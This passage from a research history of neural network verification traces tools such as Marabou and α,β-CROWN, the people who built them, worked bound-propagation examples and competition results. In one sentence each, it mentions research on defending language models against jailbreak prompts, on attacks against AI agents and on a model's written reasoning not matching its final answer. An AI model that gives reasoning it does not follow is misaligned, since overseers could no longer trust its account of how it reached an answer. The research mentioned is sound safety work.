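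| Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng | MIT PhD, 2020 | UC San Diego | Interpretability, robustness |
| Kaidi Xu | Northeastern PhD | Drexel, 2021–2025, then City University of Hong Kong | Verification, attacks, uncertainty |
| Huan Zhang | UCLA PhD, 2020; Carnegie Mellon postdoc, 2021–2023 | Illinois, from August 2023 | α,β-CROWN, control |
| Haoze Wu | Stanford PhD, 2024, with Barrett | Amherst College, from 2024 | Marabou, automated reasoning |
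| Linyi Li | Illinois PhD, 2023, with Bo Li and Tao Xie | Simon Fraser, from August 2024 | Language model evaluation, explanation |
| Zhouxing Shi | UCLA PhD, 2025, with Cho-Jui Hsieh | UC Riverside | Verification, control, language models |

Fast-Lin and its successor CROWN, which compute bounds much as DeepPoly does, appeared in 2018 from a collaboration that included Zhang at UCLA and Weng at MIT. Shi joined the UCLA group later. None of the three comes from the eight laboratories in the previous section. Xu and Li also trained elsewhere, but are included because they helped build α,β-CROWN. Papers, competition entries or dated pages confirm six of the nine posts as of 2026, but the evidence for Shi, Xu and Weng is older or undated.

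### Katz, Wu and the joint upkeep of Marabou

Katz and his Stanford colleagues kept developing Reluplex together after he left his postdoc there for Hebrew University. His Young Academy of Europe profile shows that he came to the project from software engineering, having written his doctorate under David Harel at the Weizmann Institute before spending two years with Barrett. In 2019, a year after Katz joined Hebrew University, he and his Stanford colleagues released Marabou, a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex solver. The two universities still shared the work five years later, when *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) described the second version. Seven of its 17 authors were at Stanford and six at Hebrew University.

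The Jerusalem group also developed its own methods. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020), Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Katz replace a network with a smaller one before verifying it. They build the smaller network so that any property it satisfies also holds for the original. A violation in the smaller network may be a false alarm, as with the boxes Pulina and Tacchella drew in Genoa. Combining the method with Marabou made the tool considerably faster.

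Omri Isac, a doctoral student of Katz, works on proof production. A verifier is a large program and may contain mistakes, so Marabou can now produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the tent network, suppose the solver has split at x = 0.5 and is searching for y ≥ 0.6 on the left side. There f₁ is at most 0.5 and f₂ is at least 0, so y = f₁ − 2f₂ is at most 0.5 and cannot reach 0.6. The proof records which equations to add up, and with what weights, to reach such a contradiction. It must also justify each limit, such as f₁ ≤ 0.5, that came from a ReLU rather than an equation.

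For the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 problems, containing more than 1.46 million separate cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the cases, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest. These checks partly make up for Reluplex's lack of a guarantee against rounding errors. As of 2024, proof production did not work with some of Marabou's features, including its parallel mode.

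Katz has kept his adviser's method but widened its use. Three of the four 2026 papers listed under *Katz, Guy* in ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning conferences, concern formal explanations. One common kind is a set of input features that is enough to determine the network's answer. For example, a verifier can test whether a patch of pixels is enough to make an image classifier output "stop sign" by letting every other pixel vary. The fourth paper is about finding the part of a network that performs a given task, also with provable guarantees.

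Haoze Wu helped write the first version of Marabou as a new doctoral student and was first author of the paper on the second. His CV still lists it as a system under development. He works at Amherst College, which has no doctoral program, and this limits how many successors he can train, although he is also affiliated with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Broadcom. More of the recent work he selects for his homepage concerns automated reasoning in general than neural network verification. A 2024 paper combines language models with conventional program verifiers, and one from 2026 uses formal verification to examine how researchers grade systems that turn questions into database queries.

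### How Marabou took up bound propagation

In 2019, Marabou's developers compared it with Columbia's ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. With four processor cores, Marabou was generally no faster. They concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning about the network as a whole, which was ReluVal's strength. Reluplex had handled each ReLU as a separate constraint, without using the network's layer structure. The first version of Marabou already included ReluVal's symbolic bounds, but it still worked mainly by searching for an assignment that satisfied every constraint.

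Marabou 2.0 changed both the bounds and the search, and the tent network shows how the two work together. Like Reluplex, the program looks for an input with y ≥ 0.6. It first computes bounds using what Wu and colleagues call "DeepPoly/CROWN analysis", a name that treats methods from two research groups as one. For this network, these bounds don't settle whether such an input exists.

The search then uses DeepSoI, which replaced Reluplex and works on all the ReLUs together instead of repairing them one at a time. For a unit with input b and output f, it measures how far f is from b or 0, whichever is nearer, because a ReLU can return only those two values. It then tries to lower the sum of these errors within the triangles that enclose the units. A point where the sum is zero is a genuine counterexample. Here the lowest possible sum is 0.1, at x = 0.5, f₁ = 0.6 and f₂ = 0, where the first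 unit's output is 0.1 too high.

DeepSoI makes some of its choices at random, so its failure to reach zero proves nothing, and Marabou has to split. Before Marabou searches either half, it recomputes the bounds with the new limits. After the split at x = 0.5, these bounds complete the proof without further search. In a large network, the same step may fix many other units as active or inactive, leaving fewer to split on later.

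The original Reluplex procedure therefore no longer runs by default, but Marabou remains a solver in the Stanford tradition. It still settles questions completely by splitting into cases, and accepts almost any set of constraints. That flexibility helped Katz's group test a robot's navigation controller. They linked several copies of the network, one for each time step, and asked whether the last state could equal the first. A solution meant that the robot could loop forever. Marabou found such loops where gradient-based methods found none, and the researchers later observed some of them on the real robot.

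Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 problems from four applications. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These gains reflect both bound propagation and a rewrite of much of the program. For instance, Marabou 2.0 represents a split by changing a variable's limits instead of adding an equation, which alone more than halved the simplex solver's running time.

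In 2021 Haoze Wu was an intern at VMware's research group, where one of his three mentors was Gagandeep Singh, who had recently finished his doctorate at ETH. Wu, his three mentors and Barrett published a method for verifying Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers. They wanted to prove that users could not get a job scheduled earlier by misstating what it needed. The property held for most but not all of the job profiles they examined. The paper's bounding method is now one of seven in Marabou. Wu also mentored Tom Zelazny, a master's student at Hebrew University, and they published improvements to DeepPoly-style backward substitution with Barrett and Katz.

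CROWN was published in 2018 and DeepPoly in 2019, so the Marabou team could have implemented them without meeting anyone from ETH or UCLA. Personal contact is documented for one of the seven bounding methods. By 2026, Marabou researchers were also using the vocabulary of abstract interpretation. Min Wu, who worked on DLV at Oxford and then became a postdoc with Barrett, lists a 2026 paper on "parameterized abstract interpretation" for transformers, the type of network behind language models. Five of its six authors also worked on Marabou 2.0.

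Marabou came second overall in the 2023 competition and first among the verifiers that ran without a GPU. It is not among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, but Isac (2026) still taught a hands-on tutorial on it that July, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. He gave the tutorial again in September at FMCAD (2026), a formal methods conference in Graz. In the July tutorial, he credited bound propagation to the ETH group's DeepPoly paper. Marabou's splitting rules now include one from the branch-and-bound work of Bunel and colleagues.

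### Two traditions at Illinois

Singh was the first of two colleagues from different traditions to join the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award* (Seidlitz, 2021) reports that, of his two advisers at ETH, Vechev contributed programming languages and formal methods, while Püschel advised on designing fast algorithms. In the first few years, they told Singh to concentrate on the technology and not worry about papers. The result was two public tools, ELINA for ordinary programs and ERAN for neural networks. Singh said he hoped to pass on the same kind of training.

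His new group, the FOCAL Lab, first applied abstract interpretation to a practical problem. Engineers often retrain or compress a network after someone has verified it, and even a small change invalidates the old proof. Between 2022 and 2023, Singh announced papers that aim to reuse earlier work by transferring proofs, sharing them between related problems and verifying networks incrementally. In 2024 the group released ConstraintFlow, a small programming language in which researchers can write the analyses that certify neural networks.

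Zhang came to Illinois in August 2023 with α,β-CROWN, a tool that was already winning competitions. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's page *Huan Zhang* lists his main appointment in electrical and computer engineering and an affiliation with computer science, which is Singh's department. He kept the UCLA method and continued to improve the tool. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports that in 2024 his team placed first on all 21 benchmarks, ahead of seven other teams. The 2026 entry lists nine people, with Xiangru Zhong as student lead and Zhang as faculty adviser. All nine are at Illinois, whereas the collaboration once spanned several universities.

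These researchers had links before Zhang moved to Illinois. In 2021 Zhang gave a guest lecture on scalable verifiers, *How Can We Trust a Black-box?*, for an Illinois course. That autumn Singh taught "Logic and Artificial Intelligence", according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's page *Gagandeep Singh*. Linyi Li, then a doctoral student there, helped design and was lead teaching assistant for a course called "Logic and AI" that term, which was almost certainly the same course. In 2022 Li and his adviser Bo Li joined Zhang, Xu and others on a paper that added cutting planes to bound propagation. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any behavior of the real network. Linyi Li co-led the α,β-CROWN team in 2023. These links don't explain why Illinois hired Zhang, but they show that people there were using his methods before he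 arrived.

The two traditions have collaborated but remain separate groups. The Intelligent Control Lab's page *Wei, Tianhao* lists NN4SysBench, a 2024 study of verification for neural networks used inside computer systems. Zhang, Singh, Xu and Liu, four of the nine researchers in the table, were all co-authors. Only Zhang's line has continued in the competition. ERAN is not on the 2026 list, and Singh is not a member of the α,β-CROWN team.

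Wu and colleagues put DeepPoly and CROWN into Marabou as a single analysis, so incompatible mathematics does not explain this separation. The two Illinois groups differ more in the work they do around that analysis. Singh's work on proof reuse and ConstraintFlow continues the program analyst's interest in constructing and describing sound methods. Zhang's team has concentrated on solving more problems on a GPU and applying the verifier to control systems. A doctoral student at Illinois can learn from both, since Singh regularly teaches formal software development and trustworthy AI, and Zhang's recent courses include embedded system verification and machine learning.

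Of the 19 former doctoral students and postdocs on the SRI Lab's alumni list, only four hold faculty posts elsewhere. Two of them are at Illinois, which may make ETH's presence there look larger than it is. One of the two, Sasa Misailovic, did not co-author the AI2, DeepZ or DeepPoly papers.

### Verification in the service of robotics and control

During her one year at Stanford, Changliu Liu worked on organizing other researchers' verification methods. *NeuralVerification.jl* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) implements a range of published methods in one programming language, so a newcomer could compare Reluplex with ReluVal or DeepZ without learning three separate programs. Liu also wrote the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* with Arnon and four other co-authors, all of them at Stanford. She later co-founded VNN-COMP, and her group at Carnegie Mellon published a new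 toolbox, *ModelVerification.jl*, in 2025.

Changliu Liu's own subject is robotics. According to the Intelligent Control Lab's page *Professor Changliu Liu*, she taught a course on provably safe robotics five times between 2019 and 2025, and neural network verification is one part of it. A 2024 paper from her group applies verification to control barrier functions, which assign each state of a robot a score that separates safe states from unsafe ones. To prove that the robot cannot cross the boundary, an engineer needs to know how quickly the score can change. If a neural network computes the score, the verifier has to bound the network's derivatives as well as its outputs, so the group extended bound propagation to derivatives. Most of the lab's news in 2026 is about robots, including four papers at a large robotics conference.

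Zhouxing Shi has stayed closer to his adviser's method. Four of the six publications he selects for his homepage concern bound propagation, branch-and-bound or verifiable networks. Two of these involve Lyapunov functions, which give each state of a controlled system a value similar to energy. If the value falls at every step, the system must settle down. Researchers can use a verifier to prove that the value falls from every state in a region, a harder condition than a classifier giving the same answer for all images close to one photograph. A fifth paper defends language models against prompts designed to get around their refusals, and he lists language model alignment among his interests.

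Kaidi Xu also still lists formal verification as a research interest, alongside attacks on AI systems and methods for measuring their uncertainty. According to the City University of Hong Kong's page *Professor Kaidi XU*, he left Drexel in 2025, so the 2026 competition report probably credits Drexel for α,β-CROWN because he used to work there.

### Interpretability and language models

Weng has moved furthest from her doctoral topic, toward interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do. Her older homepage, written when she was about to join UC San Diego, lists verification with provable guarantees among her research areas. The UC San Diego page *Lily Weng* instead emphasizes automated tools for explaining large models. She has not dropped guarantees altogether, since UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy* describes a federal grant for her project on interpretable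 networks with guaranteed robustness.

Linyi Li completed a thesis on certifying deep learning systems in 2023, then spent a year at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, working on training data and evaluation for language models. At Simon Fraser, he still describes certified deep learning as one of his interests, but the three 2026 papers he announced in July are about language model benchmarks and explainable AI. One of them adapts PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages, to find which words most influenced a model's answer.

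Singh's group has turned to language models without him leaving for a company. In June 2025 he announced six new preprints, five of them about language models or agents built from them. Their subjects include attacks on agents and cases where a model's written reasoning does not match its final answer. The sixth is about training compressed networks with guarantees. Neural network verification remains one of 14 topics on his homepage. In his biography for POPL, a programming languages conference in January 2027 (*Gagandeep Singh*), he describes the group's work as certifying, monitoring and synthesizing "frontier AI systems".

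Two of the nine groups, Li's and Singh's, now publish mainly on language models, judging by the most recent papers announced on their pages. Xu's may be a third, since he also publishes in natural language processing, but his profile does not show how much of his work is in that field. Counting researchers who list at least one paper on language models would add Wu and Shi. Li and Singh had different advisers and started with different methods, so neither training tradition alone explains the shift. Zhang, who learned much the same bounding calculation as Singh, still leads a group that builds a verifier.

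## How did students from four universities come to build the leading verifier together?

α,β-CROWN placed first in VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2026. The team that won in 2021 had nine members at four universities: Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA. Seven papers from 2018 to 2024 describe the program's main parts, and their author lists give each writer's university at the time. No other verifier has such a full record of methods from different laboratories meeting in one program. Some parts arrived when a researcher changed university, and others through joint papers between people who stayed where they were. The search procedure at the program's center came from Oxford, where no member of the team worked.

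### A bound that runs backward

Tsui-Wei Weng and Huan Zhang were joint first authors of the two papers that began this line of work. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin. Weng was then at MIT, while Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh were at UC Davis. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN later that year. By then Zhang and Hsieh had moved to UCLA, and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research had become a co-author. According to the paper, Zhang did the work during an internship at IBM.

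Both methods start at a network's output and work back to its input. Suppose a verifier has to prove that some quantity g(x) never falls below zero. Let Wᵢ be the weights of layer i, and let Aᵢ be the row of coefficients that multiplies the outputs of layer i in the current bound. The calculation starts with the weights of the last layer, and each step back through a layer of ReLU units gives

Aᵢ₋₁ = Aᵢ Dᵢ Wᵢ.

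Dᵢ holds one slope for each unit. The slope is 1 for a unit that is always active and 0 for one that is always inactive. For an undecided unit, whose input lies between l and u, the slope depends on the sign of its coefficient in Aᵢ. A negative coefficient calls for the upper line, with slope u/(u − l). A positive one calls for a lower line, with any slope α between 0 and 1. At the input, the result is

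g(x) ≥ A₀x + c,

where c collects the constants. If each input can differ from a given x₀ by at most ε, the smallest value of the right-hand side is A₀x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values in A₀. The program can read off this number without any search.

For the tent network, proving y ≤ 0.6 means proving that g = 0.6 − y is never negative. The first unit has coefficient −1 and upper slope 1/2, and the second has coefficient 2 and lower slope α. The formula gives g ≥ (2α − 1/2)x + 0.1 − α. With α = 1/4, this lower bound is −0.15, which gives the limit y ≤ 0.75 from the first section.

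Fast-Lin gave the upper and lower lines the same slope, u/(u − l), which Wong and Kolter had also used in their dual method. CROWN let the two slopes differ and chose the lower one separately for each unit. As a result, it could prove that changes up to 26% larger were harmless. CROWN also extended the method to smooth functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid.

On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed guarantees more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, an exact method, but the range they could guarantee was two to three times smaller than the true one. On larger networks, Fast-Lin was 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solved linear programs, and its guarantees were usually within about 10% of theirs. It handled networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

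The Fast-Lin paper also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the size of the smallest harmful change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n. Here n is the number of units, and size is measured by adding up the absolute changes to each input. Fast bounds will therefore sometimes be loose, and a complete verifier has to add some form of splitting.

### Bounds for any network

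Until 2020, researchers who wanted such bounds for a new type of network usually derived and programmed them by hand. Separate groups had done this for residual, graph, recurrent and transformer networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program the gradients for each network themselves.

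Their library, auto_LiRPA, treats a network as a graph of simple operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. Each operation has its own rule for passing a linear bound back to its inputs. If several later operations use the same value, the program adds up the coefficients from all of them before it processes that value. A user who has written a network in PyTorch, a common machine learning library, gets the bounds without deriving anything.

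Kaidi Xu at Northeastern, Zhouxing Shi at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Zhang at UCLA shared first authorship. Yihan Wang, another co-author, was also at Tsinghua. Wang and Shi both joined Zhang and Hsieh at UCLA after writing a paper with them, Wang by the end of 2020 and Shi by July 2021.

The library ran on GPUs and computed differentiable bounds, so the slopes could be tuned by gradient descent. The later verifier needed both properties. Xu and colleagues used the differentiable bounds to train the first networks with guarantees from linear relaxation on Tiny ImageNet, an image collection with too many classes for earlier methods. On his page *Software*, Shi describes auto_LiRPA as the core bound computation engine of α,β-CROWN.

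### Oxford takes the verifiers apart

Rudy Bunel and his co-authors came to verification through optimization. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) had five authors, four at Oxford and one, Pushmeet Kohli, at DeepMind. They observed that a branch-and-bound program has to choose which open case to examine next, how to split it and how to bound the results. The designers of existing verifiers had already made these choices, often without describing them that way.

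Reluplex leaves the order of the cases to its SMT solver and splits on a unit that it has repaired too often. It computes its bound by replacing f = max(0, b) with the weaker conditions f ≥ b, f ≥ 0 and f ≤ u. Ehlers's Planet makes the same kind of split but uses a tighter, triangular relaxation of each unit. A mixed-integer solver branches on the 0-or-1 switch for each unit, which amounts to the same split.

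Describing the verifiers this way let the Oxford group swap parts between them. They kept Planet's splits and triangles but recomputed every unit's bounds after each split, which made the search much more effective. They also tried a new rule for splitting inputs, which quickly estimated the bound each possible split would give and chose the best one. For the estimate, they used the dual bound from Wong and Kolter's paper.

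Bunel and colleagues tested the resulting methods on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex settled 79% of them with a limit of two hours per property, while the best new method settled 98% within one hour. It matched Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. On a sample of 20 properties, it took longer than Reluplex on each case (1.8 seconds versus 0.3), but its better bounds left far fewer cases to examine.

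In their 2020 journal paper, Bunel and colleagues added BaBSR, a rule for choosing which ReLU unit to split that takes little computation. It scores each undecided unit by how much a split might improve the bound. They identified the main remaining obstacle as the time their program spent solving linear programs for its cases, which could increase considerably with the size of the network.

### Many loose bounds instead of a few tight ones

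*Fast and Complete* instead traded tightness for speed, replacing the linear programs with looser backward bounds that a GPU could compute in bulk. Xu and Zhang shared first authorship, and Shiqi Wang of Columbia was the third author. Wang and his adviser, Suman Jana, had already combined quickly computed bounds with splitting in ReluVal and Neurify, and both stayed at Columbia throughout the collaboration.

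The paper reproduces the Oxford algorithm and marks its own changes in blue. The program picks several hundred cases at once, splits them, and bounds the halves in one batch. It tunes the slopes α by gradient descent, a method later called α-CROWN. If 12,000 undecided cases accumulate, it calls a linear-programming solver.

Tuned slopes can give a better bound than the solver, even though the solver finds the exact optimum of its own problem. The linear program keeps the limits l and u of every hidden unit fixed and optimizes only the output. Gradient descent can also improve the hidden limits, because they depend on slopes in earlier layers, and better limits make the lines fit more closely.

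The test used three classifiers of small color photographs, called Base, Wide and Deep, that the Oxford researchers had used before. The new program kept Oxford's splitting rule, so any gain came from the bounding. On the Deep network, it took an average of 82 seconds per property, compared with 2,855 for BaBSR with linear programs and 1,846 for the best verifier that still used linear programs. It ran out of time on 1.6% of the properties, compared with 54% for BaBSR. Every run had a one-hour limit, so the average times understate the difference.

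Members of the Oxford group were moving branch-and-bound to GPUs at the same time, using a different bounding method called Lagrangian decomposition. On the hardest properties of the Base network, the two programs took nearly the same time, 634 seconds for the American team's and 628 for Oxford's. On the Deep network, Oxford's took 230 seconds, almost three times as long as the American team's. The two groups had no authors in common and reached a similar combination within months of each other, so it is hard to argue that only the people who joined this team could have combined GPU bounding with branch-and-bound.

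### How a multiplier replaces the solver

*Fast and Complete* still needed its solver because a backward bound leaves out part of each split. If the verifier splits on the tent network's second unit and takes the case x ≥ 0.5, the unit becomes a straight line with slope 1. The calculation uses that slope but still lets x range from −1 to 1, so it gives the limit y ≤ 3, reached at x = −1, which is outside the case.

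Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the missing condition into the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that sets how much weight the condition gets. For a split unit with input z, the program adds −βz to the bound if the case requires z ≥ 0, and +βz if it requires z < 0. The added term is never positive for an input that belongs to the case, so the sum is still a valid lower limit on g. The backward step becomes

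Aᵢ₋₁ = (Aᵢ Dᵢ + βᵢᵀ Sᵢ) Wᵢ,

where βᵢ lists the multipliers for layer i. Sᵢ contains −1 for each unit split to its active side, +1 for each unit split to its inactive side and 0 for the rest.

In the example, this gives g ≥ (1.5 − β)x − 0.9 + 0.5β. With β = 0, the lowest value is −2.4, which gives the useless limit y ≤ 3. With β = 1.5, x cancels and the limit is y ≤ 0.75. A linear-programming solver using the same triangle for the first unit would also find 0.75. Wang and colleagues proved that if the hidden limits are fixed, the best α and β always give exactly the solver's optimum. The program can do better if it tunes the hidden limits as well.

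A limit of 0.75 is not enough, so the verifier also splits the first unit. If that unit is active, g ≥ (1 − β)x − 0.4 + 0.5β, and β = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5. If it is inactive, the case is the impossible one from the first section, where x would have to be both below 0 and at least 0.5. With a second multiplier γ for the first unit, the bound is

g ≥ (2 + γ − β)x − 0.4 + 0.5β.

Setting β = 2 + γ cancels x and leaves g ≥ 0.6 + 0.5γ, which proves the specification even with γ = 0. As γ grows, the lower limit on g rises without end. No real input could satisfy that, so the program can detect that the case is empty. *Fast and Complete* had kept its solver to detect such cases. On the other side of the first split, where x < 0.5, the same calculation gives limits of 0.5 and 0 and completes the proof.

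Any multipliers β ≥ 0 give a sound bound, so the program can stop tuning them after a few steps without reaching the optimum. The calculation has the same form as the original backward pass, so a GPU can do it for a large batch of cases at once.

The table gives average times in seconds for 100 properties on each of the three image networks, with a limit of one hour per property. FSB, a newer splitting rule, takes the units BaBSR ranks highest and tests each with a quick bound before choosing one.

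| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 | 2,871 | 2,751 |
| ERAN, from ETH | 806 | 632 | 546 |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 | 496 | 106 |
| BaDNB, on a GPU with FSB | 309 | 166 | 10.5 |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 | 118 | 6.1 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 | 78 | 5.7 |

When both used Oxford's splitting rule, β-CROWN was about 10, 24 and 450 times faster than the version that used linear programs, partly because of the GPU. It was 1.8 to 2.6 times faster than BaDNB, which also ran on a GPU and used FSB. Most of the running times for other verifiers come from their own authors' reports, so small differences mean little.

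β-CROWN was also useful when the search stopped early. On one network for handwritten digits, plain CROWN could prove robustness for only 1% of the images tested. A much more expensive method, semidefinite programming, proved 43% but took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds. Attacks on the same network showed that no verifier could have proved more than 76.5%.

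### Who worked where in 2021

The certificate VNN-COMP (2021) awarded on July 19 of that year lists all nine team members. The table shows each member's university as listed on the certificate and on the seven papers. A dash means the person was not an author that year.

| Team member | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan Zhang | UC Davis, UCLA | UCLA | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon | Illinois |
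| Cho-Jui Hsieh | UC Davis, UCLA | UCLA | UCLA | UCLA | UCLA |
| Kaidi Xu | – | Northeastern | Northeastern | Drexel | – |
| Xue Lin | – | Northeastern | Northeastern | – | – |
| Zhouxing Shi | – | Tsinghua | UCLA | – | UCLA |
| Yihan Wang | – | Tsinghua, UCLA | UCLA | – | – |
| Shiqi Wang | – | Columbia | Columbia | Columbia | – |
| Suman Jana | – | Columbia | Columbia | Columbia | Columbia |
| Zico Kolter | – | – | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon |

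These affiliations can be out of date. The August 2022 paper still lists Shiqi Wang at Columbia, although he worked at Amazon from May, according to his homepage.

Only Zhang and Hsieh are authors of all seven papers. The other members joined through one of them or through an earlier member. Jana, Lin, Shiqi Wang and Xu took part through joint papers while staying at Columbia and Northeastern. Shiqi Wang brought several years of experience with splitting. His homepage lists papers from ReluVal to β-CROWN and a doctoral thesis called *Efficient Neural Network Verification Using Branch and Bound*.

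Kolter's arrival looks more like the result of Zhang's move to Carnegie Mellon. He first appears on the β-CROWN paper, when Zhang was a postdoc there. Kolter had developed the dual method with Wong, and the team knew of it from print before he joined, since *Fast and Complete* had already noted that its slopes α corresponded to Wong and Kolter's dual variables. *Beta-CROWN* also derives its multipliers a second time from a dual problem, but the papers do not show what Kolter added in person.

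The clearest borrowing was from Oxford, although none of the nine team members was there, nor was any author of the seven papers. The 2021 verifier used Oxford's search procedure, offered Oxford's splitting rule as an option and was tested on networks that Oxford researchers had used. The Oxford group had released the code and data for its 2017 paper, so other researchers could work from those as well as the written description.

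Two facts weaken this as evidence that published papers alone were enough. Wang and Jana had already built their own splitting verifiers at Columbia, so the team didn't have to learn splitting from Oxford. Author lists also don't show informal contact. A footnote in *Beta-CROWN* credits some results for a rival verifier, PRIMA, to personal communications with PRIMA's authors, who are not listed on the paper. Similar exchanges with Oxford may have gone unrecorded.

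The 2021 team won five benchmark categories and the overall prize. Two of the categories, "eran" and "marabou-cifar10", were named after rival verifiers.

### Cutting planes and curved functions

After that victory, the team noticed that its program sometimes timed out on problems that an ordinary mixed-integer solver could solve quickly, occasionally without splitting them into subproblems. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the solver's cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten a relaxation.

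Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the tent network's two units. For every x, f₁ exceeds f₂ by at most 0.5. The triangles do not include this fact because each encloses only one unit, so at x = 0.5 they allow f₁ = 0.75 and f₂ = 0. Adding the single inequality f₁ − f₂ ≤ 0.5 gives y = (f₁ − f₂) − f₂ ≤ 0.5, which proves the specification without any splits.

Earlier backward bounds could not use cutting planes in general, since these inequalities may connect units in distant layers or involve the solver's 0-or-1 variables. The new method, GCP-CROWN, gives each inequality its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for a split. A standard mixed-integer solver, with its own branching turned off, generates the inequalities on the CPU while the GPU continues to split and bound.

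GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in oval20, a benchmark from the 2020 competition, averaging less than five seconds per problem. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool of 2021. It used a mixed-integer formulation from other laboratories, including MIT, and an off-the-shelf solver. Linyi Li and Bo Li joined from Illinois for this paper.

The last of the seven papers, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), dealt with functions that have no straight pieces. A ReLU is straight on each side of zero, so zero is the only sensible place to split it. A sine curve stays curved wherever the program splits it, and some splitting points are much better than others. The paper's method, GenBaB, chooses the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines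 on both sides. Calculating this during a proof would be slow, so GenBaB works out good splitting points in advance for a fine grid of possible limits l and u and stores them in a table.

GenBaB also handles values that several functions share. In an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, the same stored value is an input to both a multiplication and a smooth function, so one split can tighten the relaxations of both. To choose the next split, GenBaB estimates the benefit of each candidate using linear bounds it has already computed.

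On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, GenBaB raised the share of verified problems from 4% to 60%. It also made it possible to check networks for managing electrical power grids, where the specification itself contains nonlinear formulas. Five of the paper's six authors had been on the 2021 team and were now at four universities, with Zhang at Illinois. The sixth, Qirui Jin, was at the University of Michigan.

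### A team at one university

The competition team had changed by 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight members, all at Illinois, like the 2026 team. The team also thanks five other people for working on the verifier in 2025, including Shi, who was still at UCLA. No one on the team has publicly explained why it came together at one university. One possible explanation is that a professor recruited students to work on an existing program.

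The program has changed less than the team. It still uses branch-and-bound, and its 2025 description still lists CROWN, auto_LiRPA, α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and GenBaB. That year's main addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the limits on hidden units. On one set of control problems, it reduced the number of cases and the running time by more than half each.

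The newer members have also taken the verifier further into control engineering. Li and four colleagues, four of the five from the 2025 team, wrote a 2026 tutorial on how an engineer can express a machine's equations of motion, its controller and a safety condition as a single PyTorch program. α,β-CROWN can then bound the program's output, prove that the condition holds or search for controls that minimize an objective function. The engineer does not have to derive new bounds for each machine, because auto_LiRPA can compute them for any graph of supported operations.

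Zhang was the only person on both the 2021 and 2025 teams. The other seven members of the 2025 team had written none of the seven papers, but they kept the verifier in first place.

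## Did the methods spread through people, or through papers, code and competitions?

Thirteen verifiers entered VNN-COMP in 2026, six more than in 2025. Twelve pass bounds or sets of values through a network, and most also split problems into cases. Only three of the twelve come from groups whose leaders helped found the field. The teams behind the other nine learned the methods elsewhere, and the competition's records often show how.

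### Five ways for a method to travel

A method can reach a new group when someone who knows it takes a job there or writes a paper with the group's members. The group can also implement a published algorithm itself or install another team's code. Shared formats and benchmarks let a team check whether its own version works, but they aren't enough to learn a method from.

Each way of spreading a method should leave different evidence. If methods spread only through researchers who change groups, groups without such a researcher should try the methods and fail. A joint paper can explain why a group adopted a method only if the paper concerns that method and appeared before the adoption. Researchers who work from papers will cite them and write their own program, perhaps in another programming language, while those who reuse code have to load it into their program and accept its limits. If benchmarks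 matter, teams that run the same tests should make fewer of the mistakes those tests catch.

Two classic studies found that written instructions were often not enough. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he studied built a working one from written sources alone, or with advice only from a go-between who had never built one. The physicists who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, though even that did not always help. Some of the knowledge passed between them without anyone being aware of it. For instance, one electrical lead had to be short, and a visitor could copy a short lead without realizing that its length mattered.

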